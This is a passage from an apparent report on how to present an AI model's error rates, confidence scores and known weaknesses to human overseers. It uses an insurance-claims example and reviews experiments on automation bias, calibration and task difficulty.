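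Half the participants read the system's false alarm rate before each block of images, and they trusted the system more than those who didn't. When the system raised more false alarms, uninformed participants became readier to report a mine (their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01), while informed participants barely changed (1.12 to 1.09). But knowing the rate did not make people better at telling images with mines from those without. Participants were right on 81% to 82% of images with the system, compared with 84% in a later block without it.

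The study does not report how often people caught the system's errors. Work on this kind of disclosure often measures only trust. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated driving, also uses trust as its outcome.

Still, knowing the type of error may help an overseer more than knowing the overall accuracy. Knocton and colleagues' numbers imply that when the system drew a box around an object, it was correct 87% of the time with the first setting and 79% with the second. When it drew no box, it was correct 80% and 88% of the time, respectively. An overseer who knew this would know to check the unmarked images more carefully with the first setting and the marked ones with the second. An overseer given only the overall 83% would not know which images needed more checking.

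The participants' script said that the system would give a false alarm on 24% (or 12%) of the trials. These were percentages of the images without a mine, which made up half the total, so the true shares of all trials were 12% and 6%. An employer can avoid this confusion by giving the error rate for each answer the overseer will see on the screen.

Suppose the insurer tested its model on 1,000 claims. The model marked 600 as covered, of which 40 were wrong, and 400 as not covered, of which 10 were wrong. It is 95% accurate overall, but 1 in 15 of its "covered" decisions is wrong and only 1 in 40 of its "not covered" decisions. (Statements about the kinds of claims on which the model fails go further in the same direction.)

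### Candidate wordings for one model

The table lists ways to describe this model.

| Wording | Evidence | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is correct on 95% of claims." | A high figure led people to follow the model more in the speed-dating experiments. In the tissue task, "80% correct" did not differ significantly from no figure. | Deference; catch rate |
| "The model is wrong on 5% of claims." | Vicente and Matute found the highest catch rate with this kind of wording, but not significantly higher than with "correct". | Catch rate |
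| "The model gets 5 claims in every 100 wrong." | Indirect: Lai and Tan found that a count of correct answers reduced agreement when the stated accuracy was low. | Deference |
| "1 in 15 of its 'covered' decisions is wrong, and 1 in 40 of its 'not covered' decisions." | Indirect: disclosing a false alarm rate increased trust and steadied people's criterion in Knocton and colleagues' study, without improving discrimination. | Trust; performance on the task |
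| "AI can make mistakes, so check its decisions." | A similar warning helped in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments and made little difference during AI use in the other. | Catch rate |
| "The model was right on 95% of test claims and our overseers on 90%." | Indirect: people followed a model more after seeing its score and their own. | Deference |
| "The model is about as reliable as [something familiar]." | He, Buijsman and Gadiraju found no change in reliance and lower final accuracy. | Deference; final accuracy |
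| "The model is correct on 93% to 96% of claims." | No direct test. The range is the statistical uncertainty from 1,000 test claims. | None |

The insurer could start by testing the fourth wording against the first. The evidence for the fourth is thin, but it is the only wording in the table that gives overseers a reason to examine some outputs more closely than others. It also states the errors as counts and avoids the word "correct", and either feature may help on its own.

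## Showing the model's confidence on each case

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, case confidence varies from claim to claim, so an overseer could use it to decide which outputs to doubt. If the model's confidence is 70% on the water-damage claim and 99% on the next, she knows which to read more carefully. Whether this works depends on two easily confused properties of the scores.

### Calibration and separation

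Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. They separate right outputs from wrong ones if the wrong ones tend to get lower scores. Scores can have either property without the other. The table shows three ways of scoring the same 1,000 claims, of which the model gets 950 right.

| Scores | Confidence shown | Claims | Wrong outputs | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
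| Flat | 95% | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| Sorted | 99% | 800 | 8 | 99% |
| Sorted | 79% | 200 | 42 | 79% |
| Inflated | 99% | 800 | 8 | 99% |
| Inflated | 95% | 200 | 42 | 79% |

Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the flat scores are useless for finding errors because they only repeat the overall figure. With the sorted scores, 42 of the 50 errors are in the fifth of the claims given the lowest confidence.

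Suppose the overseer is right on 90% of the claims in both groups and her errors are independent of the model's. By the formula for disagreements, the model is right in 92% of their disagreements on the 99% claims and in only 29% on the 79% claims. With the sorted scores, she should follow the model on the first group and herself on the second. She then gets 972 claims right and catches 38 of the 50 errors. With the flat scores, her most accurate policy gets 950 right and catches none. (The gain depends on her being better than the model on the low-scoring claims. If she is right on only 79% of them, she gains nothing.)

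The inflated scores separate right outputs from wrong ones as well as the sorted scores do. But an overseer who believes the 95% will expect the model to be right in 68% of disagreements, defer to it every time and catch none of its errors. An employer can correct inflated scores by checking past outputs and replacing each score with the share of outputs at that score that were right, but no relabeling can make flat scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on whether people learn to reinterpret an AI's scores, includes an extreme case in which the AI is more likely to be right when its confidence is low. An ideal observer who knew this could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time.

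### Confident human advisers

Well before anyone tested it with AI, psychologists found that confidence impresses people. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to a press release from Wake Forest University (2001), two thirds would rather have hired that adviser. Price and Stone conclude that people use a "confidence heuristic", assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

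Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether feedback about past errors corrects this. People guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, saw a fictional adviser's answer and then revised their guesses. Confident advisers reported about 95% confidence in each answer, and unconfident ones about 30%. Some advisers of each type were right about all five photographs, and the others were wrong about all five.

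In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They gave advice from accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and advice from inaccurate ones 0.54, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference. Advisers who had been both confident and wrong received the lowest credibility ratings. Feedback therefore corrected the influence of confidence, but 0.54 is still high for advisers who are repeatedly wrong. Participants may have relied on them partly because they believed the advisers had seen full-body photographs. The formula also counts any change in a participant's estimate as movement toward the advice, which can inflate the result.

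The second experiment, with 377 people, varied the feedback on the adviser. When feedback was free, advisers' influence again depended on their accuracy. Without feedback, people gave confident advisers a weight of 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, whether or not the advice was right. In a third condition, people could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy, and the weights were 0.77 for confident advisers and 0.54 for unconfident ones. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

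The result on buying feedback is the most worrying for oversight, because it suggests that people check a confident adviser less. People who bought feedback gave confident and unconfident advisers almost the same weight, but since they chose to buy it, they may have been more careful to begin with.

Some people respond to confidence differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seemed very certain. They also found that people take variation in an adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser could even seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. A model whose confidence scores vary a lot might therefore seem discerning to overseers even if the variation is unrelated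 to its errors.

### Models with generally high or low scores

In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, each of the 1,224 participants worked with a model whose confidence scores were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. Some models were right on 55% of the first 20 dates, and the others were right on 95%.

Among people with the 55% models, higher confidence scores raised the average belief that a prediction was correct by about 7 percentage points, or 0.72 standard deviations. Their effect on the switch rate was 0.15 standard deviations and may have been zero. Stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised belief by less than 3 points but raised the switch rate by 5.5 points. After participants saw a summary of the model's results, its confidence had no detectable effect on switching, while observed accuracy had a large effect (0.75 standard deviations).

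Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also point out that participants stated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's score, so participants may have used the score as a starting point. Or people may switch only when their belief passes a threshold, in which case a 7-point rise would often not be enough to make them switch.

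None of this shows whether confidence scores help people find errors. The main comparison was between people who saw only high scores and people who saw only low ones, so the scores worked much like a second figure for the model's overall reliability. For three of the four models behind the experiment, the scores were also only weakly correlated with correctness on the 40 dates (between 0.18 and 0.28, not statistically significant), so participants who ignored them may have missed little useful information.

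### What happens when the scores are wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) deliberately made an AI's confidence scores too high or too low. Their 252 participants judged whether city photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, but its accuracy was 70% in every case. People working alone were right on about 65% of the photographs.

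In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photographs and then judged 30 more, all without feedback. In the second, new participants first read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, with an explanation of the term. They also got feedback on each practice photograph and, after the practice, a summary of the AI's accuracy. They then judged the last 30 photographs without feedback.

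Li and colleagues define their measures loosely, but their figures are consistent if each rate is a share of either all the photographs the AI got wrong or all those it got right. The table is based on that interpretation.

| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Switched to AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched to AI's answer when it was right | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
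| 60% (too low) | No | 30% | 17% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28% | 27% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41% | 27% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32% | 20% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 27% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 32% | 20% | 8.0 |

(People who already agreed with the AI had no reason to switch, which is why the figures for right answers look low.)

Confidence scores only ten points too high led people to accept many more of the AI's mistakes, and scores ten points too low led them to reject correct answers. Without help, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified it as such.

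The warning and feedback raised those shares to about three quarters, but people's decisions hardly improved. Those with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy gain was about the same as before. They trusted the AI's answers less as well as its scores, although its answers were no worse than those other participants saw. An overseer who knows that a score is too high still doesn't know which answers are wrong.

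Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered, and the comparison is between two separate experiments. Li and colleagues also counted an AI as calibrated if its average score matched its accuracy, a test it could pass by giving every case the same score. Still, the results suggest that an employer whose AI gives overconfident scores should correct them before showing them, because a warning is a poor substitute.

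### Accurate confidence labels that did not help

The confidence labels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) met both conditions. In each of 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, helped by an aid that recommended the better one 75% of the time. About half also saw each recommendation labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that the aid was right 90% of the time with the first label and 60% with the second. Both figures were accurate, and 80% of the aid's errors carried the "somewhat" label.

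The experiment also compared two displays. The basic one showed how the aid ranked the importance of speed, fuel use and avoiding detection. The fuller one added the aid's scores for each vehicle and the conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. The aid's errors came from leaving out or miscalculating one of these conditions, so a careful participant could spot them in the fuller display.

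| What participants saw | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence labels | 73% | 12% | 1.99 |
| Confidence labels | 72% | 11% | 1.98 |
| – missions labeled "somewhat confident" | 74% | 13% | 1.87 |
| – missions labeled "highly confident" | 64% | 9% | 1.80 |
| Basic display | 72% | 14% | 1.81 |
| Fuller display | 73% | 9% | 2.15 |

Participants used the labels, since they objected more readily when the aid's stated confidence was lower. But they did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and over all missions the labels made no difference.

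One reason may be that the labels could not have improved accuracy much. In training, students in the label group had chosen correctly on 82% of missions without the aid. If they had followed every highly confident recommendation and otherwise used their own judgment, they would have been right about 86% of the time. They were actually right about 85% of the time, compared with 84% for the group without labels.

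The fuller display improved discrimination, almost entirely because people rejected fewer correct recommendations. The share of wrong recommendations they caught barely changed. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore warn that such displays can also lead people to accept wrong advice.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an aid that recommended which way to steer a simulated ship to avoid a collision. In one experiment, half of the 56 students saw a confidence score with each recommendation. Recommendations to turn were right 59% of the time when the score was 65–69%, 73% of the time when it was 70–74%, and always when it was 75–80%. The scores distinguished reliable recommendations from unreliable ones well, but this was hard to see because accuracy varied by 41 points and the scores by only 15. Participants would have had to work out for themselves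 that recommendations to turn were always right when the score was 75% or higher.

The confidence scores had no significant effect on any measured outcome. Students who saw the scores followed 61% of the wrong recommendations, while those who didn't followed 51%. A confidence display should lower that rate, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

In their other experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that the aid took into account a navigation rule, which was usually to turn right and pass behind the other ship. The students followed 61% of the correct recommendations to break the rule and turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because the earlier version of the aid ignored the rule, and there was no control group. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the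 students steered more safely as a result.

### Uncertainty in words

Language models can express doubt in the text itself, with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of research on this, says language models are often overconfident and argues that they should express uncertainty more as people do. Overseers may then respond to a confident model as they would to a confident person. Earlier studies collected in *U-Lens* (2026) found that verbal uncertainty can affect trust, agreement with the model and performance on the task.

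Words are also vaguer than numbers. Tatasciore and colleagues told the students in their study that "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Without such a definition, an overseer who reads "this is probably covered" has to guess whether that means 60% or 90%, and the model may not use "probably" consistently.

The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on how much of the answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people saw a language model's uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words), about relations within the answer, or about the answer as a whole. Marking individual tokens made people agree with the model more without making them better at detecting errors, perhaps because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, the same danger that Sah and colleagues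 found with confident advisers. Showing uncertainty about relations or the whole answer also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

Explaining an AI's uncertainty may have little effect on its users. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither these ratings nor how much participants said they relied on the AI.

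### Why the results conflict

Some confidence displays have worked. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Highly confident advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. Tatasciore and colleagues' students could not use this shortcut, because advice labeled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time. They had to work out which of that advice was wrong without help from the label.

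The score's usefulness also depends on whether people can check the answers themselves and whether they have time to check them all. Someone who can't tell Chicago from San Francisco must rely mostly on the score, so any error in it carries over into her decisions. Someone who can work out the answer herself needs the score mainly to decide which cases to check. The score helps her little if she has time to check every case, as most of the students choosing vehicles probably did. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms did help in experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, where people had to do a second task at the same time. An overseer with a long queue of claims is more like those people, so single-task laboratory studies may understate how much good scores would help her.

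The format of the display seems less important, provided that people can see the differences between scores. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, showing an aid's confidence did not improve decisions, whether as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. The meaning of the verdict may matter more. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested AI lie detectors that were right 54% or 89% of the time, at five levels of confidence. People wrongly rejected confident judgments that someone was lying. At an insurer, a high score on a fraud warning may therefore have a different effect from a high score on a "covered" verdict.

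### When to show, hide or route by confidence

Before showing any scores, the employer should compare them with the right answers on a few hundred past claims of the kind the overseers handle. If wrong outputs score about as high as right ones, the employer should not show the scores. If the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones well but are too high or too low, the employer should first replace each score with the observed accuracy of outputs that received it. Even the corrected scores may be wrong for the claims an overseer disputes, for the reason given earlier.

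Showing corrected scores makes most sense when overseers can check a claim properly but don't have time to check every one. A few broad score bands are probably enough. For the 200 low-scoring claims in the first table, the screen could read "The model gets about 1 in 5 claims like this wrong." The case for showing scores is weaker when overseers can't check the answer. A score next to the model's verdict can also cause over-reliance, as it did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

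The employer can also use the scores only to decide which claims people review. This routing avoids most of the problems in this section, because overseers don't have to interpret a score or decide how far to trust it. The scores don't need to be calibrated either, as long as the employer sets the cutoff from audited results. The employer would select the same 200 claims with the sorted scores as with the inflated ones.

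At the insurer's earlier figures of $30 per review and $2,000 per wrong decision, reviewing those 200 claims costs $6,000 and the eight errors among the other 800 cost $16,000. The total of $22,000 is less than the $30,000 for reviewing every claim. It is more than the $14,200 for sending only disputed claims to the second reviewer, but that figure excludes the time an overseer spent reading all 1,000 claims first. The insurer should tell the people who review the 200 claims the model's accuracy on those claims (79%) rather than its overall accuracy.

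Both approaches are weakest on the eight high-confidence errors. If reviewers see the scores, a 99% will make those errors harder to catch, just as the students caught fewer errors labeled "highly confident". If the insurer routes claims by score, nobody reviews those errors at all. The insurer should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the high-scoring claims, without the scores. It could also use that sample to find out if the model's accuracy on those claims had fallen below 99%.

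## Allowing for task difficulty and saying where the model is weak

An overseer notices that a claim is difficult as she reads the file, even without a confidence score. People tend to rely on advice more when they are unsure, which works well if the model is still accurate on difficult claims. If it isn't, she will defer most on the claims where it makes most of its mistakes.

### More weight on advice for hard questions

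The best-known study of this is Gino and Moore's *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (2007), in which people guessed the weights of strangers in photographs. In one experiment everyone received advice, and in the other people could choose whether to get it. LeCompte's *How Investors Do (or Don't) Take Advice* reports that one experiment had 61 participants, mostly university students, and that the advisers were other participants who generally knew no more than they did. The best policy was therefore to average their own guess with the adviser's. Participants instead gave advice too much weight on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

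Difficulty should not have mattered, because the best weight depends only on the ratio between the two people's errors. If a harder question doubles both errors, the best weight stays at 0.5. In Gino and Moore's explanation, a hard question lowers people's confidence in themselves and raises their confidence in others, because they notice their own uncertainty directly but overlook that the adviser is struggling with the same question. On easy questions, they feel sure of themselves and forget that the adviser probably has good reason to feel sure too.

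The explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are in doubt. Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice* is a web page about who handled the paper's data. In a 2024 note on that page, Moore wrote that he believes Gino collected, entered and analyzed the data. He never had the raw data, and he reports that a replication "fails to confirm" the results. He is unsure what to think of the paper's claims.

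There is better evidence that deference rises with difficulty. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people. Participants estimated the size of a crowd in a photograph, saw advice and estimated again. In the first experiment, they gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones (0.08 in the analysis with the most controls). Describing the advice as an algorithm's, rather than as the average guess of 5,000 people, added another 0.04 on hard photographs.

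In the first two experiments the advice was always the true count, so people were right to move further toward it when their own guesses were poor. In the third, half of the advice was double the true count. People gave this bad advice 0.11 less weight than the good advice on easy photographs, but the reported coefficients imply that the gap disappeared on hard ones. Bogert and colleagues say only that people responded to difficulty and quality in combination. If the gap did disappear, people were worst at telling good advice from bad on the hard photographs, where they relied on advice most.

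How hard a question feels may affect people's use of advice as much as how hard it is. Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025), in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, had 177 people judge the age and trustworthiness of faces. On both tasks, people who found the judgments harder gave advice more weight. The researchers also measured actual difficulty by how far people's first estimates were from the average of earlier participants. Greater actual difficulty went with more advice-taking for age but less for trustworthiness.

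*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people were more likely to use an automated aid when the task was labeled difficult, whether or not it was. An employer who warns overseers that slow-leak claims are "difficult" may therefore make them defer more to the model. It is safer to tell them that the model is often wrong on such claims.

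### A type of claim that is hard for both

Suppose 200 of the insurer's 1,000 test claims show signs of a slow leak and the other 800 are routine. Across all 1,000 claims, the accuracies in the table average 95% for the model and 90% for the overseer, the same figures used so far. The formula for disagreements gives the next two rows, assuming errors are independent within each type of claim. The last row is an assumption about the overseer's behavior, in line with the experiments above.

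| | Routine claims (800) | Slow-leak claims (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 99% | 79% |
| Overseer's accuracy without the model | 92% | 82% |
| Disagreements | 71 | 63 |
| Model right in disagreements | 90% | 45% |
| Overseer adopts the model's answer in disagreements | 40% | 70% |

On slow leaks, her accuracy falls by 10 points and the model's by 20. She notices only her own drop, so she defers to the model more than on routine claims, when she should defer less.

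If she chooses at random which disagreements to concede within each type, she gets about 918 claims right and catches 15 of the model's 50 errors. If she swapped the two rates, conceding 70% of routine disagreements and 40% of those about slow leaks, she would get about 937 right and catch 23 errors, with almost the same overall switch rate (56% instead of 54%). If she knows only the type of claim, her most accurate policy is to side with the model on every routine claim and with herself on every slow leak. She would then get 956 right and catch 34 errors.

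Hard cases don't always call for less deference. If her accuracy on slow leaks were 70%, the model would be right in 62% of those disagreements, and she should usually follow it. To know which advice to give, the employer needs both the model's accuracy and hers on each type of claim.

### What a reliable aid does on hard cases

Zhang and colleagues tested difficulty and reliability together. Thirty-six students classified shapes as closer to a circle or to an ellipse, either with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time, or without help. Each condition had 400 trials, with feedback after every one. Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on trials with a wrong suggestion equals the catch rate.

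People were 8 percentage points less accurate on hard shapes when the aid's suggestion was wrong than when it was right, compared with 4 points on easy shapes. The gap was also larger with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid, for which it was not statistically significant. A better record made the aid's mistakes more harmful, even though people learned the right answer after every trial.

The aid's mistakes probably lowered accuracy more than the reported results show. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% aid was wrong, because they took such scores as a sign of inattention. But a student who paid attention and trusted the aid could have scored just as badly.

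In a second experiment, with another 36 students, the aids appeared in random order. The better aid improved accuracy on hard shapes but made no detectable difference on easy ones, and wrong suggestions again did more harm on hard shapes. The 82% aid seems to have been equally accurate on easy and hard shapes, so it was reasonable to rely on it more for hard ones, but few employers can assume their model is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones.

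### What an easy mistake costs

A mistake on an easy case might also change how much an overseer trusts the model on other cases. If she sees it misread a plainly worded exclusion, she may doubt that it can handle a slow leak. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies, by Madhavan, Dzindolet and others, in which failures on easy tasks reduced trust and reliance more because people noticed them more.

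Task difficulty may have only a modest effect on how people rate an AI, compared with the effect of making any mistake at all. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated AI systems that look for people in a train's path. Missing a person lowered the rating by about 30 points even when that person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human could easily have seen them.

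*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also reduce use of a generative AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with forks. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

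The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Easy errors did lower people's expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

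So an easy mistake seems to cost a model more in people's opinion of it, but it's less clear that it costs more in use. The bids may be too blunt a measure to settle this. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% would cut the expected value of a $0.50 reward by 20 cents, yet bids fell by only 6. (Success also depended on the participant's own instructions to the tool, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

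The average bid can also hide what people learned. The new diagrams were a mix of easy, medium and hard ones. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the hard ones, and the average might not have moved. Anthis and colleagues don't report bids separately for easy and hard diagrams, so their results can't show whether trust lost on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

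Other evidence suggests that it would. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. But a general loss of trust wouldn't necessarily protect the insurer on slow leaks, where the overseer is least sure of her own answer. It could instead lead her to reject more of the routine decisions, which the model almost always gets right. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

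### Models that fail where people expect success

An overseer who checks the difficult-looking claims most carefully relies on her own sense of difficulty, which may be a poor guide to what is difficult for the model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarizes several studies of this problem. In one, people who saw another person do one task could predict fairly well how that person would do on a different task, but they predicted language models' performance poorly. In another, by Dreyfuss and Raux, people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for language models.

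Researchers call the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do the "jagged frontier". According to the same summary, management consultants could do worse with GPT-4 than without it when a task lay beyond that boundary.

At the insurer, the model might interpret an engineer's ambiguous report correctly and then overlook that the policy had expired a week before the damage. An overseer would be unlikely to look for that mistake, because no competent colleague would make it. She could learn the pattern if she received feedback on enough claims, but she would learn it faster if someone who had audited the model told her.

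### Describing known failures

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this remedy with 225 people. Each participant identified fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, and 25 had help from an AI and were told it was 90% accurate. The other 25 had the same help and overall figure, plus a description of how accurate the AI was on two types of case.

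Each person judged 30 items. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and five came from each of two groups on which the AI was much less accurate than usual. The descriptions appeared only on the ten items from those two groups.

Descriptions could improve people's final accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's failures on items with descriptions and relied on the AI more on items without them. Their ratings of how trustworthy and helpful the AI was did not change significantly.

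The descriptions did not always help. They add little when people would have spotted the mistake anyway or can't supply the right answer once they know the AI is wrong. For example, someone who learns that an AI confuses two species of bird still has to tell them apart. The second problem doesn't arise when the model decides only whether a claim is covered, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other. But the overseer must still judge which of the model's slow-leak decisions to reject.

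Cabrera and colleagues drew three design principles from earlier research. A description should tell people whether to override the AI and how, it should be short and easy to remember, and it should cover only failures that are common or serious. They warn that people start to ignore messages that appear all the time. They also explain that developers don't fix every failure they know about because retraining a model to remove one fault can introduce others, and the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find.

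Little similar research seems to have followed. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of how people handle AI errors, and Cabrera and colleagues' is the only one they list that told people where the AI tended to fail. They consider such descriptions promising but say the evidence is limited. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in their review. In one of the studies, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

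The evidence for failure descriptions therefore comes largely from one experiment with online workers, in which only 25 people per task saw them. The reasoning for using them is stronger than this evidence, because a description, unlike an overall figure, helps an overseer judge which of the model's claims are more likely to be wrong.

### Whether overseers relax on everything else

Overseers who hear about slow leaks may stop checking the other claims. This concern is reasonable, because Cabrera and colleagues also found that people relied on the AI more where they saw no description. In their experiment this helped, because the AI was more accurate on those items.

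It would help at the insurer too, if the audit is right. In the example above, the overseer catches about 4 of the model's 8 errors on routine claims but also rejects 38 correct outputs. If she accepted every output on routine claims, she would miss those 4 errors but avoid the 38 false rejections. On slow leaks, she would catch 34 errors instead of 10 if she kept her own answer whenever she disagreed with the model.

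The danger is a weakness that the audit missed or that appeared later. Suppose the insurer has counted storm claims as routine, and an update leaves the model wrong on 45 of 300 such claims. She would have caught about 25 of the errors with her old habits, but she will catch none if she has stopped objecting to routine claims. Cabrera and colleagues described both weak groups they had selected, so their experiment doesn't show how people respond when a weak group isn't mentioned.

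To reduce this risk, the statement should give an error rate for the remaining claims, so that overseers don't assume those claims are all correct. It should also list any types of claim that the employer hasn't tested, because overseers can't otherwise tell an untested type from a safe one. The employer should recheck the figures whenever the model changes.

### Choosing the types

Overseers must be able to recognize each type from the file. They can recognize "claims with signs of a slow leak" but not "claims unlike the model's training data". Cabrera and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people worked best with AI systems whose errors followed simple, predictable rules. If the model fails only on slow leaks in older buildings with two previous claims, a broader category may be more useful, even though it is slightly less accurate.

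An employer that searches through many types of claim will also find some on which the model looks weak by chance. If the model is 95% accurate on each of 40 types and the employer tests 20 claims of each, about three types will appear to have an error rate of at least 15%. The employer should confirm any apparent weakness on new claims before announcing it.

### A worked reliability statement

Splitting the insurer's audit by type and by the model's answer makes the advice more specific:

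| Type of claim | Model's answer | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | Covered | 90 | 36 | 40% |
| Slow leak | Not covered | 110 | 6 | 5% |
| Routine | Covered | 510 | 4 | 1% |
| Routine | Not covered | 290 | 4 | 1% |

If the overseer is right on 82% of slow-leak claims whatever the model's answer, the model is right in only 25% of disagreements when it has marked the claim as covered. When it has marked the claim as not covered, it is right in 79%. The warning should therefore concentrate on the "covered" decisions. The insurer could give overseers this statement in training:

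> You can recognize **slow leaks** by staining, rot or mold in the file. When the model marks one of these claims as covered, it is wrong about 2 times in 5, so check the plumber's report for how long the water had been escaping before you approve the claim. When it marks one as not covered, it is wrong about 1 time in 20. On **burst pipes, appliance leaks and storm damage**, the model is wrong about 1 time in 100. We have found no pattern in these errors, so you may see one on any of these claims. We have not tested the model on **commercial buildings**, so work out your own answer first. These figures come from 1,000 claims that we audited in September 2026, and we will update them when the model changes.

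The insurer could show only the sentences about a "covered" decision on the claims screen, and only for slow-leak claims that the model has marked "covered". The overall 95% figure can stay in the training material.

An overseer who kept her own answer on those claims and followed the model on all the others would get about 970 of the 1,000 right, compared with 950 if she always followed the model. She would catch about 30 of its 50 errors, fewer than the 34 she would catch by keeping her own answer on every slow leak, but she would also reject fewer correct outputs. The 40% error rate comes from only 90 claims, so the true rate could be from about 30% to 50%. At either end of that range, she should still trust her own reading over the model's when it marks a slow leak as covered and she disagrees.

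## Arranging the review so that overseers judge for themselves

An overseer can't trust her own reading over the model's unless she has formed one. If an insurance claim opens with the model's verdict, "covered", followed by a paragraph of reasons, she may read the file mainly to see whether it fits that verdict. She can also infer something about the model's reliability from the layout, whatever she was told in training. She may take a verdict in the first line as a sign that the model has settled the matter, and a blank field for her answer as a sign that it hasn't. Employers should therefore choose what overseers see, and when, as carefully as they word an error rate.

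### Evidence without a verdict

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, whose accuracy figures appeared earlier, is the most detailed test of what to show overseers. Their AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. Because the output came in parts, the researchers could show people some parts and hide others.

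They ran ten separate groups of about 72 paid raters each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, from the search results alone to everything, including the verdict and a confidence score. The last group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Every group with AI help read in the tutorial, and again on the screen, that the information could be misleading. The main results cover the 280 low-confidence sentences from the earlier calculations. The AI's verdict was right on only 60.5% of these sentences.

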